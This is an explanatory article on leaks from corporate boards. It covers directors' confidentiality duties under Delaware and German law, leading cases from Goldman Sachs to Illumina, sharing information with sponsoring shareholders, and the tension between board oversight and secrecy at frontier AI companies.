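# Leaks from corporate boards: directors' duties, company responses, and what frontier AI boards can safely be told

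## What directors know and how it leaves the boardroom

A board leak is the unauthorized disclosure of information that a person holds because of a seat or role in a company's boardroom. The leaker is usually a director, and the recipient may be a reporter, a large shareholder, a stock trader or a competitor. Some leaks are crimes. Others may breach a director's duties to the company without being criminal, and people in business and the press disagree about how much those matter. Directors receive company secrets so that they can supervise the people who run the company, and leaks affect how well a board can do that job.

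### What a board does

In most companies the shareholders elect the directors. The law gives the directors, acting together as a board, authority to manage the business or to direct the people who manage it. Boards of large companies nearly always leave the management to executives. They choose the chief executive, approve the biggest decisions (such as a merger or a new issue of shares) and check how the executives are doing. Directors do not all have to agree, since a majority normally decides.

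Executive directors, such as the chief executive, have a management job at the company as well as a board seat. Outside directors have no such job, and many are executives, investors or academics elsewhere. They meet a handful of times a year, with calls in between. Being outside management leaves them freer to criticise it, but it also means that they see little of the company themselves and learn most of what they know from executives.

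Goldman Sachs is a well-documented example. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, sued Rajat Gupta, one of the bank's outside directors. According to the SEC's *Complaint*, chief executive Lloyd Blankfein had a long-standing practice of telling directors how the bank was doing, at meetings, by phone and on "posting calls", conference calls held outside the formal meetings. Blankfein and the finance chief worked from daily and weekly profit-and-loss statements, and the directors heard a presentation based on them. According to Fortune's *Goldman's $17 million boardroom betrayal* (2011), which drew on the SEC's allegations, Blankfein rang Gupta and other outside directors in June 2008, a week before Goldman was due to announce its quarterly results, and gave Gupta the numbers. Directors briefed this way get the figures early and in whatever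 framing the executive chooses.

Directors need more than bare figures to oversee an organization. Scovell (2006) argued in *Disclosure of Confidential Information by Directors*, a paper on not-for-profit corporations, that effective oversight frequently requires candid presentations and debate as well as access to non-public information. The same is true of company boards, so directors leave meetings knowing the company's secrets and what everyone in the room thought of them.

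### Three kinds of confidential information

A leak hurts different people depending on what information gets out. Katz's *Boardroom Confidentiality Under Focus*, which draws on a 2014 article he wrote with Laura McIntosh, sorts confidential company information into three categories.

Proprietary information, such as a manufacturing process, source code, or a list of what each customer pays, has commercial value because competitors lack it. If it leaks, the company loses some of its advantage at its shareholders' expense, and it cannot take the knowledge back from a rival who has read it.

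Inside information concerns the company's finances, operations and strategy, such as quarterly results before publication or a takeover under discussion. Much of it is material non-public information, meaning unpublished facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Trading on such facts, or tipping off someone else who trades, can be illegal. It harms other investors, who buy or sell at a price that the news is about to change. A leak of market-sensitive facts can also harm the company by setting off an SEC investigation, according to The Lipton Archive's *Boardroom Confidentiality* (2006), a memo by the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton.

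Sensitive board information is what directors said and thought, and how they voted. It includes their opinions of the chief executive, of a possible acquisition and of each other, and how an argument developed over several meetings. A trader or competitor may find little use for this information, but leaking it harms the people in the room and makes them less willing to speak openly next time. The law firm Akin Gump says directors cannot be open if they fear seeing their comments in tomorrow's newspaper. According to Lipton's memo, individual directors also face a legal risk because they can be responsible for misleading statements attributable to them.

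Katz says that leaks in general risk harming the company, but that harm to the board's functioning is certain once its deliberations become public. The second claim is strong, given that he argues from professional experience rather than from a count of what boards did after a leak. His firm, Wachtell Lipton, is also known for defending boards against dissident shareholders. Such harm is still plausible, because a director who doubts the chief executive has an obvious reason to keep quiet if the chief executive may read about those doubts.

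Companies have often written rules for inside information that don't cover boardroom discussions. Akin Gump observed in 2013 that almost all public companies had insider-trading policies but few expressly restricted disclosing board deliberations. ACG, an association of corporate dealmakers, likewise warns that a policy protecting "material, non-public information" may not cover what directors say to each other.

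One remark can reveal more than one kind of secret. In *USA v. Gupta*, the appeals judge Kearse (2014) recounted how, in July 2008, Gupta told a hedge fund manager that Goldman had held "a big discussion" about buying a commercial bank, perhaps Wachovia, and that the board was divided. The possible purchase was inside information about strategy, and the split among the directors was sensitive board information. At Goldman, even the fact that a subject had come up at a board meeting was confidential.

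### What counts as a board leak

Companies routinely authorize the release of confidential information. They publish results, brief their lawyers and show plans to bidders who have signed confidentiality agreements. Under Regulation FD, an SEC rule, an American listed company that gives material information to selected investors or analysts generally has to give it to the public as well. The authority to disclose belongs to the company, acting through its board or the people the board has appointed to speak. Believing that disclosure would help the company does not by itself give a director that authority.

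Whether a disclosure is a board leak also depends on the position of the person who makes it. A hacker who breaks into the website where directors read their papers has stolen board information, but nobody in the boardroom has disclosed it. Employees can also leak on a huge scale without involving the board. *The Leak* (Ogunlesi, 2026) describes how whistleblowers copied files at Deutsche Bank, took them out of the bank and passed them through lawyers to two journalists. The files later reached more than 230 journalists at over 50 outlets, and a lawyer for the whistleblowers said his clients had also given the data to American and British authorities. Unless one of the whistleblowers held the files because of a role in the boardroom, this was not a board leak.

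An employer can usually dismiss an employee who leaks, unless whistleblower laws prevent it, but directors cannot dismiss a fellow director, because that power generally belongs to the shareholders. An inquiry into a board leak is also more awkward than an ordinary staff inquiry, because the suspects may include the people who ordered it.

### Four routes out

Board information leaks to the press, a sponsor, a trader or a competitor, and motives vary with the recipient. Gerut (2019), reporting the views of crisis adviser Davia Temin, described directors who lose an argument in the boardroom and turn to the press to pressure their colleagues. Activist investors may feel allegiance to their own firm, and founders who fall out with a board may leak to win investors over.

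William Ackman's letters about the department store chain J.C. Penney are a famous case of disclosure to the press. Ackman is an activist investor, someone who buys a large stake in a company to change how it is run. His hedge fund, Pershing Square, owned nearly 18% of J.C. Penney, and he had been on its board for about two years. On 8 August 2013 he made public a letter urging the board to find a new chief executive within 30 to 45 days. Benzinga's *J.C. Penney Board Responds Quickly To Bill Ackman (JCP)* reported that the chairman, Thomas Engibous, complained that the media had received the letter at the same time as the directors. The next day Ackman released a second letter, calling for Engibous to go. It was mostly about the board's quarrels, but BuzzFeed News also found some inside information in it. Ackman wrote that financial projections were getting worse and that the company's "aggressive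 inventory purchases" troubled him. J. C. Penney (2013) announced his departure from the board, effective 12 August.

Ackman wrote that in 15 years on boards he had never before released a public letter to a board he was sitting on, and he called it "the last resort", as reported by D'Innocenzio and Anderson (2013), in *Ackman pushes for J.C. Penney chairman to leave*. It is hard to say how much damage he did. Katz lists a dramatic fall in J.C. Penney's shares as part of the outcome, but the shares rose nearly 7% on the first letter before falling 5.8% on the day of the second, and the company had already lost a quarter of its sales under the previous chief executive, whom Ackman had championed. In a securities filing quoted in Fox Business' *Pershing Square's Ackman Steps Off J.C. Penney Board*, the company attributed his resignation to a disagreement over the search for a chief executive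 and its timing.

The press seldom reports leaks to a sponsor, the shareholder that nominated or appointed a particular director. Such a director, called a constituent director, may tell the sponsor what the board is doing. Katz thinks this is probably more common than leaking to the press, though he gives no count. Some of this sharing is lawful, and some has the company's express consent. Ackman said that when he joined J.C. Penney's board, the company had agreed in writing to let Pershing Square's analysts see company information so that they could help him.

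Phone and trading records can sometimes show, almost to the minute, when a leak to a trader happened. At 3:15 p.m. on 23 September 2008, during the financial crisis, Goldman's board met to approve a $5 billion investment by Warren Buffett. Gupta, who had joined by phone, left the call at 3:53. About a minute later his assistant connected him to Raj Rajaratnam, the founder of the Galleon group of hedge funds, for about 30 to 35 seconds. Galleon bought more than $33 million of Goldman shares before the market closed at 4:00. Goldman made its authorised announcement of the investment at about 6:00, two hours after the illegal tip, and Galleon's profit came to more than $1 million.

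Gupta did it again a month later, on 23 October, after the directors heard on a conference call that Goldman was heading for its first quarterly loss as a public company. He called Rajaratnam within about a minute of hanging up, and the next morning Rajaratnam sold 150,000 Goldman shares, avoiding a loss of more than $3.8 million.

No wiretap recorded either tip, and Kearse acknowledged that all the evidence of Gupta passing information was circumstantial. The evidence was still strong, and included a recording of Rajaratnam telling a colleague that he had heard about the loss "from somebody who's on the Board of Goldman Sachs". A jury convicted Gupta on four counts and acquitted him on two, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison and a $5 million fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Former Chairman Of Consulting Firm And Board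 Director, Rajat Gupta, Sentenced* (2012). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the convictions in 2014 and refused to undo them in *Gupta v. United States* (2019). Gupta argued in the later case that prosecutors had to prove he gained financially, but the judges held that maintaining a good relationship with a frequent business partner could be enough of a benefit.

Disclosure to a competitor, which would mostly involve proprietary secrets, is harder to illustrate. The danger is most obvious with an interlock, where one person or firm holds seats on the boards of two companies. A director in that position need not hand over a document, since knowing one company's plans may influence the advice he or she gives the other. Katz discusses a similar situation, in which a director knows that a sponsor will use what it learns to take business opportunities belonging to the company.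 He writes that such a director would probably have breached the duty of loyalty, the legal duty to put the company's interests first. Leaks to rivals may also be hard to detect. A newspaper story is public and a share purchase is time-stamped, but if a competitor's product comes out six months sooner than it otherwise would have, the company may never find out why.

### Oversight against secrecy

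When directors leak, executives will tell the board little, and a board that is told little cannot oversee the company. If Goldman's executives had kept the October loss to themselves until the public announcement in December, Gupta would have had nothing to pass on. But the other directors would have spent nearly two months of a financial crisis without knowing that their bank was losing money.

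At J.C. Penney, the two sides disagreed about how much the directors were told. Ackman wrote that the board was "flying blind" and that the company had cut his analysts off from information, UPI (2013) reported. He had learned from a press release that the company had hired a senior marketing executive, according to Fox Business' *Ackman pushes for new chairman at J.C. Penney*. Engibous replied that the directors were "fully informed". The public exchange does not settle who was right. If Ackman was, withholding information helped cause the leak. Executives who have just read their directors' letters in the newspapers also have good reason to put less in the next board papers.

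The problem is acute for frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their directors need test results and incident reports to judge whether a model is safe to release, but a competitor could learn from some of those documents what the model can do and how the company achieved it.

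## The duty to keep board information confidential, and its limits

Delaware law governs what the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI may do with such documents, because both companies are incorporated in Delaware. So are about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies, though few have their headquarters there. A business can incorporate in any state, and courts elsewhere in the country apply that state's law to disputes between the company and its directors. Delaware's Court of Chancery specialises in these disputes. Its judges sit without juries and explain their decisions in long written opinions, so lawyers have more past cases to rely on than in other states.

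### How confidentiality follows from loyalty

Delaware judges derived directors' duty of confidentiality from the duty of loyalty; the state's corporation statute has no such rule. A director is a fiduciary, someone legally required to act for the benefit of others, here the company and its shareholders. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), which concerned a confectionery company's president who had taken the Pepsi-Cola business for himself, the Delaware Supreme Court required "undivided and unselfish loyalty" and told directors to refrain from anything that would injure the company, as disclosing its secrets can. Ten years later, the Court of Chancery held in *Brophy v. Cities Service* that fiduciaries may not use confidential information to compete with the company or harm it.

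In *Henshaw v. American Cement* (1969), the same court applied this to a director's access to documents (Laster and Zeberkiewicz 2014). Henshaw wanted to inspect the company's books, and the company feared that he would show them to people it was suing. The court refused to make him sign a confidentiality agreement, because he already owed a duty of confidentiality as a director. If he broke that duty, the company could sue him. But the court forbade him to give the documents to the people the company was suing.

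Delaware judges presume that directors act loyally, so in practice a company that sues must show what the director disclosed, that the information was confidential, and that disclosing it went against the company's interests. In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*, Noble (2012) explained that a director who sincerely means well can still be disloyal, and that the company can establish a breach without proving that it lost money. It needs proof of loss only if it wants damages.

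Lawyers agree that the duty exists but are much less sure how far it reaches. Dearlove and Barrett (2011), two Delaware lawyers, call the duty well settled but its boundaries "far from clear", particularly when a director shares information with a sponsor. Practical Law's *Board Confidentiality and Communications* (2021) also describes the duty as not well defined. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, even what counts as confidential information is unclear. A standard guidebook tells directors to keep everything unpublished to themselves, but Moscow, in *Director Confidentiality*, found limited authority for so broad a rule, since many disclosures do the company no damage or have its express or implied consent. A director who tells a friend that a meeting was long and bad-tempered would break the guidebook's rule, but a judge looking for harm to the company might well find no breach.

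### Shocking Technologies v. Michael

Shocking Technologies was a start-up in San Jose, California, that made materials to protect electronic devices from static electricity. It had revenue of less than $300,000 in 2011 and was running out of cash. Simon Michael, a hedge fund manager, sat on its board for a group of investors. They had supplied about 60% of its capital but could choose only one of six directors, and Michael wanted them to have a second seat. In the summer of 2011 he fell out with the chief executive, Lex Kosowsky, who was asking for twice as many share options as the year before.

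The company's best hope of funding was Littelfuse, a manufacturer that could invest $3 million by exercising warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) before they expired on 5 December. Michael spoke several times to Paul Dickinson of Littelfuse and told him that no other investor was then likely to invest, although people around the company thought two others were still considering it. He also urged Dickinson to use Littelfuse's "leverage" to get better terms, perhaps including a board seat.

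In an email to another investor, Michael had described his plan as a "big Stick" approach and predicted that Kosowsky would first throw a fit and then "compromise to keep the company funded". At trial Michael said he wanted a more independent board, while the company said he wanted power and cheap shares. Noble thought the truth lay somewhere in between but decided he did not need to settle the question, because good intentions could not excuse conduct that foreseeably threatened the company's survival. Michael had tried to cut off the company's funding, and he had given confidential information he learned as a director to an investor negotiating with the company. Noble held that giving an investor such information, knowing and hoping that the investor would gain at the company's expense, was disloyal in itself.

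The plan failed, and Littelfuse exercised its warrants on time. In April 2012 it invested another $10 million. The company blamed Michael for the terms of that investment and for the loss of a further investment of perhaps $10 million to $15 million the previous December. Noble awarded nothing for either. Dickinson had decided against the larger December investment after watching Michael attack the management at a shareholders' meeting, which was legitimate debate. By April, Michael's information was four months old, and Dickinson, who attended board meetings as an observer, could see for himself that no other investor had appeared. Dickinson testified that Littelfuse got better terms because of Michael's "disruptions", but nobody could separate the disloyal disruptions from the lawful ones.

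The company also had to pay its own lawyers. American courts normally make each side pay its own legal fees, and Noble was wary of making an exception because a board majority could use the threat of fees to intimidate an annoying colleague. Earlier in the case, he had dismissed the company's request to remove Michael from the board, without deciding whether he had the power to do so, according to Potter Anderson's *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*.

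This is not much of a deterrent to a director considering a leak. The company had phone records, a cooperative recipient and an email setting out the plan, but after a trial it won only a finding of disloyalty and minor court costs. A company whose directors' arguments appear in a newspaper will often have less evidence and find it even harder to quantify the harm. The risk to the director grows when the loss is large and easy to trace. Many companies have charter provisions that spare directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but Laster and Zeberkiewicz point out that these do not cover disloyalty. A finding of disloyalty also harms a director's reputation, which may matter more to someone hoping for other board seats.

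On 29 May 2015 the Court of Chancery vacated the decision, including that finding, so it no longer binds anyone. The court acted under Rule 60. Part of that rule lets a party ask the court to vacate a decision in the interests of justice when events beyond the party's control intervene, according to Fox Rothschild's *Court Vacates Memorandum Opinion Under Rule 60(b)* (2015). Lawyers can still borrow the opinion's reasoning, much of which rests on older cases that remain good law.

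### Disney and the written policy

Roy Disney, a long-standing director of the Walt Disney Company, resigned in November 2003 and campaigned against its management. As a shareholder, he asked to inspect company records about executive pay. The company handed them over on condition that he keep them confidential. He then asked the Court of Chancery to let him publish ten of them, including emails from the chief executive, minutes of the pay committee and a frank letter on pay to the committee's members from his ally Stanley Gold, another former director.

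In *Disney v. Walt Disney Co*, Lamb (2005) refused to let Roy Disney, a shareholder, publish board documents about pay. The board had a written policy forbidding present and former directors to reveal its discussions, and Disney and a fellow former director had both voted for it. Lamb held that the policy deserved "significant weight" in deciding whether the documents were confidential. He accepted that shareholders have a legitimate interest in monitoring pay, but weighed this against the chilling effect on every Delaware board if any shareholder could publish directors' preliminary opinions. He also worried that Roy Disney could release selected snippets and force the company to publish more to put them in context.

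The case was about a shareholder's right of inspection, and nobody had leaked the documents. It shows that a written policy helps persuade a judge that board discussions are confidential, which is useful when lawyers disagree about what "confidential" covers. It does not establish that breaking such a policy is always disloyal. Like Katz, Lamb assumed the chilling effect without citing evidence for it. He did not rule out publication in some circumstances, such as a lawsuit over mismanagement, a contested board election, or a "smoking gun" document proving that the company had misled investors.

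### Insider trading and Regulation FD

Federal securities law protects investors as well as companies, but it covers only some board leaks. Gupta violated insider trading law because he passed valuable information to a trader and stood to benefit from the relationship. Delaware has its own insider trading rule under *Brophy*, which lets a company sue a fiduciary for the profits of trading on its confidential information.

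Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, deals mainly with authorised conversations. It covers what a company, or a senior official acting for it, tells brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade. The company must give the public the same information at the same time, or promptly afterwards if the disclosure was unintentional. Disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential are exempt.

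Under Regulation FD, a director who discloses information in breach of a duty to the company is not considered to be acting for it, and the regulation does not cover disclosures to reporters. So a director who gives a newspaper the quarterly figures to embarrass the chief executive may have broken neither Regulation FD nor insider trading rules. The company would then have to rely on the duty of loyalty, which has weak remedies.

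### Germany's criminal penalties

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In the largest companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board. Section 116 of the Stock Corporation Act expressly requires supervisory board members not to disclose confidential reports and discussions, whereas Delaware judges derived the duty of confidentiality from directors' duty of loyalty.

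Section 404 also makes it a crime for a member of either board to disclose a company secret without authority. At a listed company, the maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the member acted for money or meant to harm someone. The crime covers company secrets, such as a manufacturing process, so describing a boardroom quarrel could breach the civil duty without being a crime.

Prosecutors can act only if the company asks them to. When the suspect sits on the supervisory board, the management board makes that request, and the suspect helps to appoint and supervise its members. They may hesitate to accuse someone with that power, or be too eager to do so if the leak exposed their own mistakes.

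### Leaks, reports and public dissent

A person can reveal what happened in a boardroom without being a leaker. A report to the authorities gives information to officials who can investigate, and the law may permit it even if the company objects. In public dissent, a director tells shareholders or the press that the board is wrong, which is possible without revealing secrets. One document can combine dissent with a leak, as Ackman's second letter about J.C. Penney did.

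### Disclosure required by law

A subpoena or court order can require a director to hand over board papers or testify about a meeting, and the duty of loyalty does not forbid complying. Lamb noted that even the Disney directors expected their messages to stay private only until litigation or another legal requirement forced their disclosure.

Katz recommends that directors notify the board, its chairman and the chief executive before disclosing confidential information, and suggests that they might also have to help the company, at its expense, avoid or narrow the disclosure. Notice gives the company time to protect privileged information, meaning its confidential communications with lawyers, before anyone hands it over. But if an investigation concerns the chief executive, a warning could help them hide evidence. A policy could reduce this risk by requiring notice to an uninvolved director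 or an outside lawyer instead, and by requiring no notice where a court has ordered secrecy.

### Reporting to a regulator

Laster and Zeberkiewicz imagine a director who learns of possible crimes at the company and feels compelled to contact law enforcement. They treat doing so as a way to protect the company, and warn that a signed confidentiality agreement could put the director in an impossible position. Their argument depends on the difference between a company and the people running it. Executives committing fraud want it kept secret, but shareholders may lose more the longer it continues.

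A director who suspects wrongdoing may have misread the evidence, and an investigation is expensive even when it finds nothing. The board is supposed to act as a group, and it has committees and lawyers who can check a suspicion. These are good reasons to go to the board first, unless its members are involved, but they do little to justify staying silent if the board does nothing.

In securities cases, an SEC rule settles much of the argument. The rule, as quoted by the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer, prohibits impeding "an individual" from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording is broad enough to include directors. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 to settle the first case under the rule, over a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations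 without the legal department's permission. A board policy that required directors to ask before going to the SEC would run a similar risk.

American law does less to protect the director from retaliation afterwards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies, and an outside director is not normally an employee. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects anyone who reports to the SEC, but only against an employer's retaliation in the terms and conditions of employment. If colleagues respond to a report by declining to renominate an outside director, that director probably has no claim under either act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also limits its whistleblower protection to employees. Directors do have some protection under a federal criminal statute that forbids retaliating against anyone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal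 crime, but a prosecutor has to take up the case.

Directors can also find it harder to collect the SEC's rewards for information. Its rules generally exclude a director who heard about the wrongdoing from someone else's allegation or through the company's own compliance process, unless, for example, the director told the audit committee at least 120 days earlier. By contrast, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive expressly protects non-executive board members who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists.

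### Dissenting in public

Michael's speech to the shareholders probably harmed Shocking Technologies more than his private calls did, but only the calls were disloyal. Noble wrote that a dissident has "significant freedom" to challenge the majority and share concerns with other shareholders, but that internal disagreement will not generally justify releasing confidential information. Egan's *Dissident Director Who Harms Corporation to Further Personal Objectives Violates Duty* cites another Delaware case, *Sherwood v. Ngon* (2011), in which the court thought it important that directors "be able to register effective dissent".

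Shareholders elect the directors and can hardly choose well if every disagreement stays hidden. But a dissident director who may share only conclusions will not be very convincing. For example, the director could say that the chief executive is failing but could not disclose the confidential sales forecast that would prove it. Opinions can be confidential too, if they reveal how colleagues argued or voted. Those colleagues spoke on the understanding that the discussion was private, and the majority cannot easily answer a selective account without revealing more. Dissidents are safest when they give their own views and support them with public facts.

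Resigning can also make a disagreement public. When a director of a listed company leaves over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, SEC rules require the company to describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director has written about it. The SEC later found that Hewlett-Packard broke this rule when Thomas Perkins resigned in 2006.

### Speaking after leaving the board

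Former directors no longer have to promote the company's interests, but they still may not sell its secrets. Katz advises boards to state in their policies that confidentiality continues after a director leaves, and Disney's policy did so. Morris James' *Shamrock Holdings, et al. v. The Walt Disney Co., et al* (2005) records that Roy Disney and Gold nevertheless spent the months after they left publicly challenging how the company was run. Lamb objected to publishing the documents but not to the campaign.

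The case for keeping former directors silent is that directors would speak less freely if any colleague could publish an account a year later. But a former director can no longer vote or speak at board meetings, so speaking publicly may be the only way left to warn shareholders, or people outside the company whom its products could harm. Helen Toner, for example, spoke publicly about OpenAI after leaving its board. The age of the information also matters. In the Shocking case, news about the company's lack of investors was stale within four months, but a technical secret may stay valuable for years, and a colleague's candid remark may embarrass that person for just as long.

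## Sharing information with the shareholder who chose the director

Simon Michael, who tried to cut off Shocking Technologies' funding, sat on its board for a group of investors. Directors like him are called constituent directors, and the investors they sit for are their sponsors. Others often see constituent directors as representing their sponsors, and many constituent directors think it is their job to keep the sponsor informed. But legally they owe the same duties as any other director, to the company and all its shareholders. Directors can also have outside loyalties without a sponsor. Shivon Zilis worked for one of Elon Musk's companies while she was on OpenAI's board, but no shareholder had appointed her.

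Sponsors get their seats in several ways. A shareholder with most of the votes can elect whomever it likes. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, usually get the right to a seat by contract and often appoint one of their own partners or employees. Activist investors persuade other shareholders to vote for their candidates, or threaten an election fight until the company gives them a seat. Nathan, Amdur and Bumby, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, counted 30 companies at which dissident shareholders won seats in 2001 and 87 in 2009.

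Katz's impression that directors leak to sponsors more often than to the press fits what other advisers to boards report. Nathan and colleagues wrote that many constituent directors had probably revealed board information to their sponsors routinely. Dubin (2026), in *Calumet and VC Board Designee Risk*, says the same of venture capital directors. None of these practitioners gives numbers, but their judgement is plausible, because the director and the sponsor may both think it proper to share the information, and neither has much reason to tell anyone else. Researchers have since looked for signs of leaks in share prices after activists join boards.

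Some of these conversations are not board leaks at all, because Delaware law allows them.

### The circle of confidentiality

The circle of confidentiality is the group of people with whom a director may lawfully share the company's confidential or privileged information. Delaware judges developed the idea in disputes over legal advice. A company can normally refuse to show an opponent in a lawsuit what its lawyers told it. But since 1987 the state's courts have treated a company and its directors as joint clients of the company's lawyers, and joint clients cannot keep the lawyers' advice secret from each other. So a company generally cannot withhold advice from a director who was on the board when the lawyers gave it, even if the company and the director later face each other in a lawsuit.

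Since 1992 judges have also let directors share privileged information with some sponsors. Fioravanti (2024), in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, reviewed the cases and found that a director may do so in either of two situations, without ruling out others. In the first, the sponsor has the right to put the director on the board, either by contract or because it has enough votes. In the second, the director controls the sponsor or is a fiduciary of it, for example as the manager of an investment fund.

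*Moore Business Forms v. Cordant Holdings* (1996) is the leading case on appointment by contract. Moore had helped finance a management buyout, in which executives buy the company they run. In return, it received shares in Cordant Holdings and the right to choose a director, and it chose Rogers. Cordant later offered to buy back Moore's shares. Moore refused, and the other directors began discussing the matter without Rogers. Moore sued and asked for the legal advice they had received.

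The judge, Jacobs, held that Cordant could not withhold the advice from Moore. Everyone had understood that Rogers was on the board as Moore's representative and would stay only as long as Moore wanted. Nothing in the agreement stopped Moore from learning what Rogers learned, so if Rogers was entitled to the advice, Moore was too. A company that gives an investor a board seat without written confidentiality terms should therefore expect the investor to learn what the board is told.

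### One brain

Ira Weiss was a partner at the venture capital firm Hyde Park Venture Partners and managed two of its funds. The funds owned about 15% of FairXchange, which ran a futures exchange. FairXchange's preferred shareholders, including the funds, had a contractual right to choose one of its three directors, and they chose Weiss.

In October 2021 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase offered to buy FairXchange for $285 million, and raised the offer to $330 million the next day. Weiss wanted to hire an investment bank and consider other buyers. The other two directors, both founders, preferred to deal with Coinbase and began leaving him out. On 7 December he formally demanded documents about the deal. The next day a majority of the preferred shareholders, who had been working with the founders, removed him from the board. The sale went ahead, and the Hyde Park funds asked the Court of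 Chancery to decide what their shares had been worth. FairXchange refused to hand over legal advice from Weiss's time as a director, and told the funds to destroy any they already had.

Laster (2023), in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC*, ordered the company to produce the advice. He reasoned that when Weiss decided what the funds should do with their shares, he drew on everything he knew, including what he had learned at board meetings. FairXchange knew that Weiss ran the funds, so it could not reasonably expect to tell him something and keep it from them. The company's own lawyer had also written to Weiss, describing himself as representing the board and the shareholders, "which includes your firm and you as a board member".

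A company can change these default rules by agreeing on different ones in advance, setting up a committee that excludes the director, or telling the director openly that their interests now conflict. Laster, who had applied the same rules ten years earlier in *Kalisman v. Friedman*, found that FairXchange had stopped telling Weiss what was going on without doing any of these things.

The one-brain argument is convincing about what Weiss knew, but less so about what he could pass on. A fund manager cannot forget that a company is running out of money, but he can choose not to email its board papers to his partners. Laster filled this gap by arguing that sharing is expected, because many investors appoint directors to monitor the company and sharing information is part of monitoring. He also warned that directors share at their own risk, and can be liable if they use the information for an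 improper purpose or let someone else do so. The sponsor is not free to pass on whatever it hears, either. Fioravanti quoted an article by Laster and Zeberkiewicz, which says that permission to share with the sponsor "does not permit sharing outside of the silo".

Courts outside Delaware may be stricter. National Law Review's *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* (2023) cites a 2020 decision, *Coley v. Eskaton*, as a sign that California may let directors share information with fewer people than Delaware does.

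### Icahn and the Illumina documents

Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing equipment, agreed in 2020 to pay $8 billion for Grail, a cancer-testing company that it had spun off. It completed the purchase while European regulators were still reviewing it, and they later ordered Illumina to sell Grail and fined it €432 million. In February 2023 funds belonging to Carl Icahn, an activist investor, bought shares in Illumina. They held about 1.4% of the company and proposed three candidates for its board. In May the shareholders elected one of them, Andrew Teno, who worked for another of Icahn's companies.

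When Teno joined the board, he agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which prohibited him from giving the company's confidential information to others unless his duties required it. He could then read privileged documents on Illumina's website for board papers, and some of what he received dated from before his election. He gave privileged and confidential information to Icahn, whose funds used it in October 2023 to write a complaint accusing nine current and former directors of breaching their duties.

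The funds had another way of getting documents. A week before the election, they had asked to inspect Illumina's records under the same shareholder's right that Roy Disney had used. Illumina offered them some documents that contained no legal advice, provided that they signed a confidentiality agreement, but they never replied.

Illumina asked the court to strike the privileged and confidential passages from the complaint, and Fioravanti agreed. Icahn's funds had no contractual right to a board seat, and with 1.4% of the shares they could not decide the election. Teno did not control the funds and was not their fiduciary. The funds argued that Illumina must have known an Icahn employee would talk to Icahn, since it had sent the login details for the board website to Teno's work address at Icahn's firm. Teno said he had told another director at a board dinner that he passed Icahn "the important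 stuff", and that nobody had objected. Fioravanti was unpersuaded, because the website had a notice saying everything on it was confidential and Illumina had added further reminders shortly after that dinner.

The court's rules allow a judge to strike material that is redundant, immaterial, impertinent or scandalous. Fioravanti admitted that the Illumina passages did not fit neatly into any of these categories, so he struck them under the court's broader power to protect confidential information. The funds had filed their complaint under seal, so the public could not read it, but this made no difference because they were still using legal advice that they had no right to have. The funds argued that their complaint might not survive without the missing passages, but in April 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal (*Icahn Partners, LCP v. DeSouza*, 2024).

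Being unable to use stolen evidence in court is a real penalty for a sponsor that wants to sue, but it would matter little to one that wanted to trade on the information or compete with the company. That sponsor would still know the information after a court struck it from a filing.

Hughes Hubbard's *If You Have Someone Else’s Stuff, You’ve Gotta Give It Back* (2024) notes that Fioravanti did not decide whether Teno himself should be liable. Teno was not a defendant, and the ruling dealt only with what the complaint could contain. The judge's conclusions that Teno had no right to share the documents and had broken his agreement would help Illumina if it ever sued him. But to win damages, Illumina would also have to show what it lost from the disclosure, which Shocking Technologies failed to do against Michael.

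A venture capital fund that negotiated privately for its seat may learn what its director learns, but an activist whose candidate won a public election may not. The best defence of this seemingly odd distinction is that a company granting a seat by contract can bargain over confidentiality at the same time. Illumina had no such chance with Icahn, so it had to rely on rules that applied to every director.

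### Sponsors that trade

Fioravanti suspected that most activists would rather not receive confidential information from their directors, because a shareholder that has inside information may be unable to trade. He cited Laster and Zeberkiewicz, who had written that the law would treat such a shareholder as an insider under *Brophy*, the case that lets a company recover a fiduciary's trading profits. Recent litigation over a hedge fund, Armistice Capital, makes that less certain.

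In April 2019 Armistice owned 41.1% of Aytu, a small pharmaceutical company, and Armistice's founder, Steven Boyd, joined Aytu's board. On 10 March 2020 Aytu announced that it would distribute a rapid COVID-19 test, and its share price rose 400% by the end of the day. Armistice sold 23.5 million shares that day for $31.2 million. Over the next two days Aytu announced that it was selling 24 million shares to investors, and by 13 March the price had fallen 44%. Paul Witmer, another shareholder, alleged that Boyd had known about these plans before Armistice sold. Armistice had asked for permission to trade, and Aytu's chief executive had confirmed that Armistice held no material non-public information. Armistice sold its remaining shares on 27 April, again with permission, although Aytu's policy barred insiders from trading then.

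Witmer sued on Aytu's behalf. He settled with the directors and dropped Boyd from the case, leaving Armistice as the only defendant. Zurn (2025), in *Witmer v. Armistice Capital, LLC*, dismissed the claims against it. She found "no foothold in Delaware law" for the idea that a fund owed Aytu fiduciary duties just because its director had access to confidential information. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms That Minority Stockholder Is Not A Fiduciary* (2026), the employee in *Brophy* knew the company's secrets and also held a position of trust inside it, whereas Armistice held no such position. Zurn also objected that Witmer's theory would make every shareholder with a director on the board a fiduciary. Traynor (2026), in *Witmer v. Armistice Capital, LLC*, affirmed her decision on 27 March 2026 in a one-page order that adopted her reasons.

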